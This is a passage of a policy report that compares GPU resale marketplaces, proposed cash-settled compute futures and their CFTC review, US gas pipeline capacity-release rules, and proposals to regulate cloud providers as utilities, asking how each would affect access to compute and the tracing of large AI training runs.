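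Some end users also remain out of view. One supplier's terms, reproduced in SF Compute's *Supplier Provided*, prohibit customers from hiding their identity but make them responsible for "End Users" reached through resale, including the end users of other end users. That supplier evidently expects chains of users, regardless of what SF Compute's own terms forbid. SF Compute's own automated-research service, givemeanode, also buys nodes on the marketplace, rents them to its customers and sells the hours they leave idle. It appears on the order book as one buyer, however many customers it has. SF Compute can look up those customers because it owns the service, but it would have no such access if an outside company ran a similar one.

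Other marketplaces are designed to collect less information. Under NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, a customer and a cloud provider negotiate without knowing each other's names until the provider accepts a request. They then sign their own contract, and NVIDIA learns its capacity and duration. NVIDIA never controls access to the machines, so it has no usage records to give a regulator.

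### What a compute future would trade

A futures contract fixes a price today for something on a later date. If the contract is physically settled, the seller must eventually deliver that thing, whereas if it is cash-settled, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price, without delivering anything.

CME's two contracts are of the second kind. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each at 730 GPU-hours, which is one GPU rented for an average month. One contract is for the H100 and the other is for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. Traders could buy or sell contracts for any of the next 36 months. A one-cent change in the hourly price would change the value of a contract by $7.30.

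A developer that expects to rent 3,250 H100s next June could buy 3,250 June contracts at, say, $2.50 an hour. If the contracts settle at $3.00, it collects 50 cents for each of 730 hours, or $365 per contract and about $1.2 million in total, which makes up for the higher rent. If they settle at $2.00, the developer pays out about $1.2 million but rents more cheaply. In both cases it still has to find a provider with 3,250 H100s to spare. The contracts don't directly affect who trains what, and a hedge fund that has never trained a model could make the same trade.

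The contracts are also an imperfect hedge. They settle against price indexes published by Silicon Data, a company that tracks the GPU market, and CME Group (2026) described these indexes in May as measures of on-demand rental rates. A developer planning a large run usually reserves machines at a privately negotiated price, which doesn't necessarily move with the on-demand rate.

Futures could also have indirect effects. Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, argued in the same announcement that spending on data centres had suffered because investors had no way to hedge. If a data centre could lock in its future rents, a bank might lend it more, and more chips would come into use. This is plausible, but Wilson has an interest in the outcome, since DRW backs Silicon Data. His argument also covers only the total amount of compute, not who would get it.

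The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get access to large-scale computing. Cash-settled futures seem a weak way to provide that access. A university group short of GPUs mainly needs a small block for a short time at a price it can afford, rather than protection against price changes. Resale can supply such a block directly, and SF Compute's order book already lets people bid for machines on future dates and then receive them.

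### When a futures trade can move machines

A physically settled compute contract would have to define a standard product, including the chip, the network between machines, the region and how the buyer gets access. Whoever held the contract when it expired would receive the machines, or at least the right to use them.

Capacity can also change hands through an "exchange for physical" (EFP), in which two traders privately swap a futures position for the real commodity. Suppose the company with 3,250 spare H100s has sold futures to protect itself against falling rents, and the developer has bought them to protect itself against rising rents. The company could let the developer train on its machines in June in exchange for the developer's futures, which would cancel out the company's own. Neither would then hold a futures position.

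The fee for such trades in CME's notice is $6.00 per contract for members and $7.30 for others. The fee doesn't show that anybody plans to exchange compute this way. CME also couldn't override a cloud provider's contract, so if the spare H100s were in a reservation whose terms banned resale, handing them over in an EFP would still be a breach.

### A launch that missed its date

In August, CME Group (2026) announced that trading would begin on 5 October 2026, pending review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures exchanges. Before that date, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval in time. The contracts had apparently still not begun trading on 29 October, when *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) described exchanges as preparing to launch.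 It is unclear whether the CFTC has cleared them since.

finanzen.at's *CME startet Compute-Futures* (2026) names two CME competitors that are also developing compute futures: Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), another large exchange company, and Architect, an exchange that specialises in AI. Whether those contracts would transfer any computing capacity depends on how they settle. The CFTC expects most early compute contracts to settle in cash, because delivering GPU time poses practical problems.

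### What the CFTC wanted to know

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) appeared on 21 August, before any of this trading began, and allowed 60 days for replies. An exchange may list a new contract by certifying that it complies with the rules or by asking the CFTC to approve it. Either way, the contract must not be "readily susceptible to manipulation". To meet that standard, a cash-settled contract needs a reliable public price drawn from a market with enough trading.

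Compute may not have such a price yet. The CFTC's preliminary view is that most of the money in the market is in private two-party deals, which the parties tend not to disclose. The agency cited an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI chips installed by the end of 2025 supplied computing worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, which suggests that compute prices are poorly known.

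The CFTC therefore asked what share of transactions takes place at published prices. It also asked whether it should allow a contract to settle on data it might be unable to observe, verify or monitor. It probably shouldn't allow this for a contract on the price of large reserved blocks until sellers disclose more. An index of on-demand prices is easier to check because providers publish those rates, but it leaves out private deals. US gas pipelines, by contrast, must publicly post resales of capacity.

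Published rates also have a weakness, because providers set them. A provider that had bought 10,000 H100 contracts would gain $730,000 from each extra 10 cents on the settlement price. It could raise its on-demand rate while Silicon Data is collecting prices, and it would lose very little business if most of its customers pay reserved rates they agreed months ago. The CFTC asked what safeguards would stop a provider from doing this, or from moving machines onto or off a marketplace whose prices feed the index. DRW's stake in the index publisher deserves similar scrutiny if DRW intends to trade the futures.

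The agency also asked whether futures would make cloud providers more or less willing to disclose how busy their machines are and how much capacity they have already committed, and whether providers would allocate machines among customers differently. Futures could easily encourage providers to disclose less. A provider that knows it is about to release thousands of idle GPUs could trade on that information, and would lose its advantage by publishing it.

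The CFTC asked whether compute markets raise greater know-your-customer and money-laundering concerns than older commodity markets do, and what difficulties futures brokers would face in checking their customers. These checks apply to futures traders, most of whom would never rent a GPU.

More than 100 responses had arrived by late October, according to Srinivasan, and the CFTC was still weighing its approach.

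### Could market surveillance reveal a training run?

Futures regulators watch for unusually large positions, but the CFTC would mostly find speculators this way and miss many of the companies training large models. A company hedging the rent on 3,250 H100s for three months would hold 9,750 contracts, but a speculator might hold as many. A developer that owned its data centres, or had already reserved its machines at a fixed price, would have no reason to hold any.

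The data behind the settlement price could be more informative. The CFTC asked whether a futures exchange should have information-sharing arrangements with every marketplace and provider whose prices are used in the index. To detect manipulation, the exchange might need to know who rented machines, how many, from whom and at what price. It could then notice a customer splitting a training run across several providers, if the customer used the same name each time.

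An on-demand index would draw mainly on the wrong transactions for overseeing large training runs, because an exchange checking an on-demand price doesn't need to see the private deals in which developers reserve large blocks of compute. Even a complete record of rentals wouldn't separate training from other work. The CFTC would also be looking for suspicious prices, so a huge training run on machines rented at the going rate wouldn't stand out.

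Disclosing total capacity would help a little more. If providers reported how many H100s they had and what proportion was already committed, an overseer could judge whether developers' reported runs were plausible given the available hardware. The CFTC asked for similar estimates of "deliverable supply", which exchanges use to decide how large a position one trader may hold. Such totals could show that a lot of compute was unaccounted for, but not who was using it.

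Physical settlement would produce much better evidence, because somebody has to take delivery. A trader who received 3,250 H100s under such contracts for three consecutive months would have enough compute for a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The exchange would need delivery records anyway, and a position limit would also cap how many GPUs one trader could collect this way.

Those records would still name the trader who took delivery, who might be a dealer rather than the end user. The CFTC could close most of this gap by requiring whoever takes delivery to name the end user and report any later resale. The same requirement would need to cover an exchange for physical, because the two sides arrange the handover of machines privately and the futures exchange might otherwise record only the swap of contracts.

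## Capacity release on US gas pipelines

A company that reserves space on an interstate gas pipeline in the United States has a legal right to resell it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates these pipelines, created this right in 1992 under the name "capacity release". A pipeline operator cannot ban resale the way AWS does. In return, every resale has to go through the operator, which signs a contract with the new user and publishes that user's name.

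Reserved pipeline space has much in common with reserved compute. Pipeline customers, called shippers, pay for "firm" capacity, the right to move a fixed quantity of gas each day between two places. They pay whether or not they ship anything, and space left unused one day can't be saved for another. Pipelines also sell cheaper "interruptible" capacity, which they can cut off when firm shippers need the room, much as a cloud provider takes back spot machines.

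### Why resale goes through the pipeline

Interstate pipeline companies used to buy gas from producers and sell it to local utilities with transport included. FERC's *Order No. 636* (1992) made them separate the sale of gas from its transport. They could still sell gas, but they had to carry their competitors' gas on equal terms. FERC regarded transport as a natural monopoly and feared that a pipeline company would use it to favour its own gas business. Some proposals to separate cloud provision from model development rest on a similar fear.

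After the separation, utilities and factories that bought gas from other sellers needed their own transport capacity, and the amount they needed changed with the weather. FERC therefore required pipelines to let firm shippers release capacity they did not want.

Some pipelines had already let shippers "broker" capacity in private deals that bypassed the pipeline. FERC ended this because it could not check that sellers were treating buyers equally when there were "too many potential assignors of capacity and too many different programs". Its concern was favouritism, but anyone trying to trace sublet GPUs would have the same difficulty. Routing every deal through the pipelines left FERC with far fewer companies to watch. A federal appeals court later upheld the release rules, as FERC recounted in 1997.

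### One release from start to finish

Suppose a New York utility has reserved enough pipeline space to bring 100,000 MMBtu of gas a day from the Gulf of Mexico. (An MMBtu is a million British thermal units, a measure of heat.) It pays 50 cents per MMBtu, or $50,000 a day. From April to August it expects to need only 60,000, so it decides to release the other 40,000.

The utility first notifies the pipeline of the quantity, the dates and any conditions. It may reserve the right to recall the capacity. FERC's example was a release that lasts only while the temperature stays above a stated level. The utility may also name a buyer it has already found, say a power station offering 30 cents. The current rule, *Release of firm capacity on interstate pipelines* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires the pipeline to post the offer, its terms and the power station's name on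 a website for a reasonable period.

Other companies can then bid. If one offers 35 cents, the power station can keep the capacity by matching that price. Otherwise the pipeline must award it to the highest bidder that accepts the utility's terms. Some releases are exempt from bidding, including those of 31 days or less and those of more than a year at the pipeline's maximum rate. The pipeline must still post them, no later than when the new shipper first asks to move gas.

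If the power station matches the bid, it must meet the pipeline's usual conditions for shippers. It then signs a contract with the pipeline and receives its bills from the pipeline. Any later resale also goes through the pipeline, so after five resales the pipeline would have a contract with every company in the chain.

Up to this point a release resembles what this report calls a transfer, but the utility's own contract stays in force unless the pipeline agrees to end it. The pipeline credits the $14,000 a day from the resale to the utility's account, and the utility owes the remaining $36,000. If the power station stopped paying, the utility would owe the full $50,000. The pipeline therefore takes little risk by accepting a buyer it did not choose.

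Several state regulators and utilities objected in 1992 that pipelines would have no incentive to help with capacity release. FERC let pipelines charge an administrative fee for running the system and take a share of the proceeds when they found the buyer themselves, for instance by combining two small releases into a more attractive one.

### The rules against hidden resale

The utility could avoid all of this by carrying the power station's gas under its own name and charging for the service. The pipeline's records would then show only the utility, as a cloud provider's records show only the original customer after a sublet. To prevent this, FERC requires a shipper to own the gas it ships from the time it enters the pipeline until it leaves.

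But the utility could easily arrange ownership on paper by buying the power station's gas at the Gulf, shipping it as its own and selling the same quantity back in New York. FERC also bans these "buy-sell" deals. Its *Promotion of a More Efficient Capacity Release Market* (Order 712, 2008) recalls that the agency had considered them "a major loophole" in the release system.

Neither rule reveals who burns the gas. A trading company may buy gas from a producer, ship it on released capacity and sell it to any power station, and the public record names only the trading company. This differs from a buy-sell deal, in which the shipper buys the gas from the eventual customer, or on its instructions, and then sells it to that customer.

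Order 712 also made it easier for utilities to use asset managers. Many utilities prefer to hand their capacity to one of these specialists, which buys and delivers their gas and earns what it can from the capacity they don't need. Under the older rules, a utility had to put a discounted release up for bidding, so its chosen manager could be outbid. It also could not make a release conditional on anything besides transport, such as a promise to supply gas. FERC lifted both restrictions for asset managers.

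To stop ordinary resellers from claiming this treatment, FERC requires the manager to deliver gas when the utility calls for it, up to the full daily amount of the released capacity. This obligation must apply for at least five months of each year, or for the whole release if it is shorter than that. If a producer releases the capacity, the manager's obligation can instead be to buy the producer's gas. FERC also exempted these managers from the buy-sell ban for gas they deliver back to the utility. The pipeline still posts the release and marks the buyer of the capacity as an asset manager.

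### What the public can see

eCFR's *Reporting requirements for interstate pipelines* lists what a pipeline must publish about each release:

- the full legal names and identification numbers of both shippers
- the price, the quantity and the duration
- the points where the gas enters and leaves
- any special terms, and whether the two shippers are affiliated
- whether the buyer is an asset manager, and what it must deliver or purchase

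The information must be online before the new shipper's gas moves and stay there for at least 90 days. Pipelines also publish how much gas they could carry at each point and how much shippers have scheduled. These totals show how full the pipeline is, but not how much any one shipper moved.

No cloud provider or marketplace described so far publishes anything comparable. But even FERC's rules don't cover what the gas is used for, because the agency has little reason to care whether a buyer heats homes or makes fertiliser.

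### BP's violations

In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2007), BP agreed to pay $7 million for breaking these rules while acting as an asset manager. The violations covered 49.3 billion cubic feet of gas on 14 pipeline systems in 2005 and 2006.

BP shipped about 19.3 billion cubic feet of its own gas on its customers' capacity without a release, so the pipelines' records listed the wrong company for thousands of transactions. Another 5.1 billion cubic feet moved under buy-sell deals.

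The largest share, 24.9 billion, involved "flipping". A discounted release of 31 days or less needs no bidding, but the seller cannot simply renew it with the same buyer. BP had customers release capacity to two BP companies in alternating months, for as long as 22 months. FERC concluded that this could only have been a deliberate attempt to avoid bidding.

FERC learned of the violations from BP. After the Energy Policy Act of 2005 authorised penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, BP trained its staff on the rules. Their questions helped prompt a review of 121 arrangements, and BP reported the results to FERC in August 2006. There is no indication in the order that anyone had spotted the problem in the public postings. Title violations would be almost impossible to find there, because no release took place and so there was none to post. Flipping should have been easier to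 see, though the postings disclose whether a buyer is affiliated with the seller and not whether it is linked to the previous month's buyer.

The case may have come to light more because of the prospect of a large penalty than because of the website. FERC wrote that the penalty would have been significantly higher if BP had not reported itself and cooperated. Others have broken the same rules. FERC's *Civil Penalty Actions* records a $35,000 penalty against Missouri Gas Energy for violating the bidding, title and buy-sell rules.

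### Did capacity release lower prices or fill pipelines?

Shippers use the right to resell. FERC's staff studied 34 pipelines, and the figures imply about 32,000 releases from March 2000 to December 2001. Each release moved capacity from a holder willing to give it up to someone who wanted it, so release probably filled some space that would otherwise have gone unused. But FERC's figures don't compare how full the pipelines were with and without release.

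The evidence on prices is better. Until 2008, apart from some experiments, nobody could resell capacity for more than the pipeline's maximum rate. FERC suspended this cap for short releases between 2000 and 2002. According to FERC, only 713 releases in the staff study, or 2.2%, went above the cap. Average release prices were about one cent per MMBtu, or 5.5%, higher than they would have been under the cap. For most of the year, capacity was worth less than the maximum rate, so buyers could usually get released capacity for less than that rate.

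Despite these averages, capacity was very expensive on some days. On El Paso's pipeline, which served California during the energy crisis of 2000 to 2002, 12.5% of released volume sold above the cap. An Arizona utility complained that some El Paso capacity had sold for more than $20 per MMBtu. FERC replied that high prices on a few days reflected scarcity rather than monopoly power. That may be right, but buyers that needed gas on those days would still have faced the high prices.

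FERC argued against the cap on the grounds that it didn't protect such buyers anyway. On 5 February 2007, gas cost over $27 more per MMBtu in New York than in Louisiana, while the maximum charge for moving it there was about $1.08, including fuel. A company holding capacity could make far more by buying gas in Louisiana and selling it in New York than by releasing the capacity for $1.08. Buyers still paid the full market price of the capacity, as part of the price of the gas. These sales also produced no public record of what the capacity was worth.

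FERC's Order 712 removed the price cap on releases of one year or less but kept it for longer releases and for capacity that pipelines sell themselves. If a shipper leaves its space empty in the hope of a higher price, the pipeline must sell that space as interruptible capacity to anyone who will pay the maximum rate, so the shipper can lose that day's sale to the pipeline.

GAO's *FERC's Order 636* (1993), a study by Congress's audit office, projected that the order could raise residential bills by up to 9% in some places while many other customers paid up to 7% less. The projection is weak evidence about the effect of resale because it covered the whole order, which also changed how pipelines recovered their fixed costs. It also came from case studies that GAO said could not be generalised to the whole country.

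### Europe's use-it-or-lose-it rule

European regulators have gone further to prevent hoarding. Under EU rules, a pipeline operator can take back capacity that a shipper has reserved but isn't using, and sell it to someone else. In the main version, shippers must "nominate" the quantity they intend to move the next day. The rule limits how far they can change that nomination, which lets the operator sell the rest as firm capacity for that day. A long-term version lets the operator withdraw capacity that a shipper persistently leaves unused.

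The day-ahead rule applies only at congested border points. The *Congestion Management Procedures Guidelines* (2025) from ENTSOG, the association of European gas network operators, reproduces the test for congestion. A point counts as congested if, for example, demand exceeded supply in auctions for at least three one-month products or one product lasting a year or more. National regulators must then impose the rule, unless the operator can show that the congestion is unlikely to return within three years. Of 21 operators with congested points in 2023, 12 had adopted the rule. Most of the others relied on alternatives such as oversubscription, in which an operator sells more capacity than it has and buys some back if shippers try to use more than the pipeline can carry.

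The table gives ENTSOG's figures for congested points, in its annualised unit of capacity (MWh/h/y). "Surrender" means a shipper voluntarily returns capacity for the operator to resell.

| Measure | Offered, 2022/23 | Taken up | Offered, 2023/24 | Taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead use-it-or-lose-it | 482,556 | 8,398 (1.7%) | 165,534 | 6,980 (4.2%) |
| Oversubscription | 30,924 | 7,414 (24.0%) | 36,644 | 232 (0.6%) |
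| Surrender | 36,416 | 27 (0.1%) | 32,427 | 0 |

Buyers took almost none of the capacity that the day-ahead rule released, which ENTSOG attributes to low market interest. The rule still supplied 97% of the capacity that operators reallocated at these points in 2023/24. Shippers resold another 2,539 units among themselves, about a third of the amount that operators reallocated.

ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, ranks the measures differently in *Congestion in EU gas markets* (2026). It found that surrender and oversubscription provided more than 90% of congestion relief in 2024 and 2025. ACER covers a wider set of border points and seems to count capacity made available, whether or not anybody bought it. The number of congested points fell from 50 in 2022 to 24 in 2025, but ACER mainly credits lower demand and new infrastructure, and the legal definition of congestion also changed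 in 2024. There is therefore little evidence that use-it-or-lose-it has made a large difference.

### Which rules would suit compute?

The most useful feature of the US system to copy for compute is that the new user contracts directly with the supplier. A similar rule for compute would allow resale but require each buyer to contract with the provider, so the provider would know its new customer. Keeping the original customer liable for payment would also work for GPUs, and would remove the objection that the provider has to trust a stranger to pay.

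Cloud providers would still object to the lost revenue. When releases reduced a pipeline's sales of interruptible capacity, FERC could account for this the next time it set the pipeline's rates. No regulator sets a cloud provider's rates to cover its costs, so a provider forced to allow resale would probably charge more for reservations or offer fewer.

A plausible compute version of the title rule would let customers run only their own workloads on machines reserved in their name. A version of the buy-sell ban would then address the case that Amazon's terms leave unclear, in which a company trains a model to order and hands it to a client. But ownership of a model is harder to define than ownership of gas, because a licence can divide the rights in almost any way. Many companies also have good reasons to pay someone else to train a model. A compute rule would work better if it were based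 on who directs the training and who receives the result. It could permit contractors, as FERC permits asset managers, provided that they disclose their role.

A posting deadline like FERC's would matter more for compute than for gas. Little harm remains once a pipeline stops an improper shipment, but a developer keeps its trained model after its access to the machines ends. An overseer would therefore need to know about a resale before the training run started. Making the details public is harder to justify, because the size of a purchase could reveal a developer's plans to its competitors.

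FERC's price rules don't transfer to cloud compute because they depend on a maximum rate that the regulator calculates from the pipeline's costs, and no such rate exists for GPUs. FERC lifted the cap on short releases partly because pipelines still had to sell idle capacity at a regulated price. Cloud providers have no such duty, but they do compete with one another, whereas many gas buyers depend on a single pipeline.

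Awarding cloud capacity to the highest bidder would also work badly, because compute is less uniform than gas. One MMBtu of gas is much like another, but an hour on a B200 is worth more than an hour on an H100, and the network connecting the chips also affects the value. Dividing pipeline space can make it more useful. For example, the New York utility could release the stretch from the Gulf to Atlanta, buy gas further north and keep using the rest of its route. But dividing 3,250 H100s among 13 buyers would leave each with 250, too few to train a large model in a reasonable time. An overseer might welcome that, but the seller would probably earn less than by selling the capacity as a single block.

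Use-it-or-lose-it is an even poorer fit for cloud compute. Customers don't declare each day how many GPUs they will use the next day, so a provider would have to judge from activity whether they were using their reservations. A customer could keep its machines by running pointless jobs on them, whereas a shipper needs real gas to fill a pipeline. Some GPUs are also left idle for good reason, like the 16 spares in Foundry's example of a 128-GPU reservation. Capacity released a day ahead would suit short experiments much better than a training run lasting months. Even European gas buyers, who can use a single day's capacity, took up very little of it.

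Capacity release conflicts most sharply with AI oversight in limiting whom a supplier may turn away. A pipeline must accept any replacement shipper that meets its published conditions, because FERC wanted to prevent favouritism. A cloud provider with the same duty might have to hand thousands of GPUs to a buyer whose plans alarmed it. Capacity release rules for compute would therefore have to require identity checks, and perhaps a declaration of purpose, before a buyer could take over the machines.

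## Proposals to regulate cloud companies as utilities

American law has long placed special duties on companies whose services other businesses can hardly operate without, such as railways, telephone networks and gas pipelines. These companies may have to serve every customer on equal terms, publish their prices or stay out of their customers' lines of business. Some legal scholars want Congress to impose similar duties on cloud providers.

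*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes the general case for regulating cloud companies as utilities. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turns much of the same programme into a sample bill. The two proposals are closely related, since Ramzanali works at a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, where Sitaraman teaches law.

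Both proposals would change who can obtain scarce GPUs, but neither gives cloud customers a right to resell what they have reserved. Ramzanali's bill might stop AI developers from subletting their spare machines.

### What is supposed to be wrong with the market

Narechania and Sitaraman describe AI as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They expect a few companies to keep dominating the cloud layer because data centres are expensive and customers find it hard to leave. Customers adapt their software and staff to one cloud, and the provider may charge "egress fees" for moving data out. Some businesses have said even a 20% price cut wouldn't persuade them to switch. Large clouds also attract more outside software, which attracts more customers.

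Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do, so they rent machines to their own competitors. Ramzanali puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at nearly $14 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion. He also cites a finding by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, that one large provider gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a big AI partner.

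Of the evidence in the two proposals, this is the most relevant to training runs, because the start-up was losing access to machines and not just paying more for them. But it is a single case, and a provider with no stake in any AI company might also have put its largest customer first.

Both proposals rely on rules set in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman think antitrust lawsuits would do too little, partly because judges know little about new technology and their precedents are hard to revise.

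| | Narechania and Sitaraman | Ramzanali |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Cloud providers generally, with AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the main concern | Anyone who offers infrastructure or a software platform as a service, whatever its size, and its owners |
| Access | Serve all comers at uniform public prices | No discrimination between "similarly situated" users |
| Separation | Clouds from models and applications | Clouds from models, applications and finished software services |
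| Enforcer | An expert regulator, not specified | The FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private lawsuits |

### Equal access

Narechania and Sitaraman propose an access obligation that would require a cloud provider to accept all customers, with limited exceptions, and to treat its own AI business no better than anyone else's. The provider would also have to publish its prices and charge everyone the same. The price rule is necessary because a provider could otherwise offer a rival access at a price the rival could never pay.

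Ramzanali's sample bill forbids discrimination between similarly situated users in access, price or quality of service. The ban extends to deals with the provider's own businesses and with companies it has invested in. The bill also prohibits several specific practices:

- discounts for committed spending or large volumes
- free credits and trials
- priority for affiliated companies when supply is limited
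- egress fees
- using private data about customers' usage for any business decision except providing or improving cloud services

Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and their rules for deciding who gets priority.

The ban on discounts would end much of the trade based on Amazon's commitments. AWS could no longer sell Savings Plans, so resellers would have fewer discounts to pool. AWS could still sell guaranteed machines at a published price.

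This ban seems broader than it needs to be. Suppose a provider charges $2.00 per GPU-hour on demand and expects to rent each chip 70% of the time, earning an average of $1.40 per hour from each chip. A customer who commits to paying $1.50 for every hour, used or not, leaves the provider better off, so the lower price needn't involve favouritism. Ramzanali objects that private discounts make prices hard to compare and tie customers to one provider. Publishing the discount and offering it to anyone who makes the same commitment would solve the first problem, but not the second.

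Equal treatment is also hard to define when there aren't enough GPUs. Suppose a provider has 6,500 free H100s, and three developers each want 3,250 for 90 days. The provider owns one of the developers. It could divide the chips in several ways:

- **Equal shares.** Each developer gets about 2,167 chips, and its training run takes 135 days instead of 90.
- **First come, first served.** The provider's own developer may hear before the others that chips are about to become free.
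- **An auction.** The provider's own developer can bid very high, because the money stays within the same group. The group's only real cost is the rent it could have collected from an outsider.

The bill prohibits providers from favouring affiliates but otherwise lets them decide how to divide capacity in a shortage. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chip designers and manufacturers should also have to serve customers equally, at least until supply improves. They don't explain how to divide limited supply either.

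Enforcement would also be difficult. A regulator would have to audit the provider's decisions or wait for complaints from customers, who may be afraid to accuse a company they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore suspect that access rules alone are second best to separation.

### Separating clouds from model developers

Structural separation bars a company from certain lines of business altogether. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, stopped railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, with one exception. FERC's rule for gas pipelines was milder, since it let pipeline companies keep selling gas.

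A separation rule is relatively easy to enforce because a regulator only has to determine which businesses a company owns. It also removes the problem with the auction, because an independent developer would bid its own money. Narechania and Sitaraman would keep access rules alongside separation, since an independent cloud could still turn customers away or charge some prohibitive prices.

Under Ramzanali's bill, cloud providers would have 12 months to leave any business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished software services. They could still use AI to improve their own operations. The ban would cover ownership, control and any "beneficial interest", which the bill defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Amazon would have to part with either AWS or its AI businesses. It would also have to give up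 its stake in Anthropic if the stake gave it such information or influence. The separated companies could not share directors, employees or contractors.

The word "uses" makes this ban extremely broad. Almost every business uses some software service, so on a literal reading the owner of a cloud provider could own hardly anything else. Ramzanali's explanation of the bill describes a narrower separation, between clouds and the AI models and software that run on them. Congress would need to redraft the clause to match that explanation.

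### What would happen to resale

AWS could keep its resale bans under Ramzanali's bill as long as it applied them to everyone. A marketplace like SF Compute might argue that it is "similarly situated" to other buyers, so AWS can't turn it away for planning to resell. AWS would reply that a dealer and a developer are in different situations. The bill doesn't settle this, and neither did equal access rules for gas pipelines, where FERC had to create a separate right to resell.

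The separation rule could unintentionally restrict resale. The bill bars cloud providers from developing AI models, and an AI developer that sublet, for example, 3,250 spare H100s would arguably be offering infrastructure as a service, which would make it a cloud provider. One long private sublet might not count, because the bill adopts a standard definition of cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of resources. A developer that regularly sold its spare hours would be more likely to qualify as a cloud provider.

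A transfer would be safer for the developer because the original provider would supply the buyer directly. That would also suit an overseer, but nothing in Ramzanali's explanation suggests he intended this.

A size threshold would avoid the problem. Ramzanali considers one unnecessary because, in his view, small businesses don't participate meaningfully in the cloud market. That may be true of general cloud computing, but start-ups such as SF Compute and Mithril rent out GPUs.

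Large cloud companies also resell one another's capacity. Ramzanali cites a Reuters report from June 2025 that CoreWeave would supply capacity for Google's cloud deal with OpenAI. In such an arrangement, CoreWeave's customer is Google and the end user is OpenAI. Equal-access rules would govern the terms of both sales but would not require Google to tell CoreWeave who was using the machines.

### Objections to separation

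Companies that design chips, data centres and models together can adapt each to the others. Narechania and Sitaraman take this benefit seriously for chips and clouds, and compare it to an old dispute over whether US cable companies should open their networks to competing internet providers. Opponents of open access argued that good service depended on controlling the network, and it was hard to tell how much of that argument rested on engineering and how much on self-interest. Narechania and Sitaraman do not settle the question for AI, but note that a regulator could let chips and clouds stay together and separate only the layers above them. Ramzanali's bill also does not restrict chip design, so AWS could keep designing its Trainium chips.

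That concession doesn't help Google, which designs its own chips, runs the data centres and develops the Gemini models. After a separation, teams that now work together would have to negotiate as separate companies. Contracts could replace some of this cooperation. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, and OpenAI worked with Microsoft on the design of Microsoft's Maia chip. But in both cases the cloud company had invested billions in the developer, and the bill might forbid such a stake. These examples suggest that joint design can work without full ownership, but they are weaker evidence that it would work between companies with no financial ties.

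Another objection is that data centres are expensive to build, and a cloud provider can build them with more confidence if its parent company owns an AI developer that is certain to rent the machines. Amazon has warned more broadly that new cloud rules could discourage investment in Europe, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*.

Ramzanali replies that a break-up could benefit shareholders. Some investors would like to own a company that does only cloud computing, and some customers would rather not rent from a competitor. AWS earns about 60% of Amazon's operating income, so it could probably raise money on its own. Separation would be harder for an AI developer that had relied on its parent's cloud profits.

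A long-term contract can reassure lenders almost as well as common ownership. But the access rules in Ramzanali's bill would ban the discounts that persuade customers to sign such contracts, which would make the bill's separation rule more costly. Congress could avoid this by allowing published discounts for long commitments.

Competition from newer GPU clouds might also make separation unnecessary. Ramzanali's figures for late 2024 give AWS 31% of the world market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%, or 66% in total. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* gives 28%, 21% and 14% for the first quarter of 2026, or 63% in total. If the two sets of figures are comparable, AWS and Microsoft have each lost three percentage points, and Google has gained three.

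The newer clouds are also less independent than they look. CoreWeave's investors include Nvidia and OpenAI, and its customers include Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Ramzanali notes that CoreWeave's market value in 2025 was about one-fortieth that of the largest cloud companies. Still, a developer looking for 3,250 H100s needs only one provider with a suitable block, and CoreWeave could be that provider.

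The argument about switching costs is also weaker for training than for most cloud computing. A retailer whose website, databases and payment systems all run on AWS may need months to leave. An AI developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it elsewhere if its software runs on the new provider's chips. The main obstacle is finding a provider with enough chips, which are in short supply.

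The evidence therefore supports a narrower rule than separation. A law could forbid cloud providers from favouring affiliated developers when GPUs are scarce and require them to publish how they allocate machines. That would address the case the FTC found without breaking up any company. It would not solve the auction problem. If audits showed that providers were still favouring their own developers, the argument for separation would be much stronger.

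### What Europe has done so far

European law has concentrated on helping customers switch cloud providers. The EU Data Act requires providers to assist with the switch, and from January 2027 it will bar them from charging for it. The right to switch doesn't oblige a competitor to accept the customer, and it doesn't let the customer resell the rest of its reservation.

Free switching would make it only slightly cheaper to hide a training run by splitting it across several providers, because egress fees are already small compared with the cost of training. At an illustrative fee of 8 cents per gigabyte, moving a partly trained model of 20 terabytes costs $1,600, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million.

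The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places stricter duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The European Commission began investigating AWS and Azure under the Act in November 2025. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, although neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*, the Commission cited their investment, their large user bases and the difficulty of switching. It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud.

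AWS has about 30% of the European market and Azure 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. AWS says the market is competitive and the Data Act already covers interoperability, the ability of different clouds to work together. Microsoft complains that the Commission has overlooked the growth of Google Cloud.

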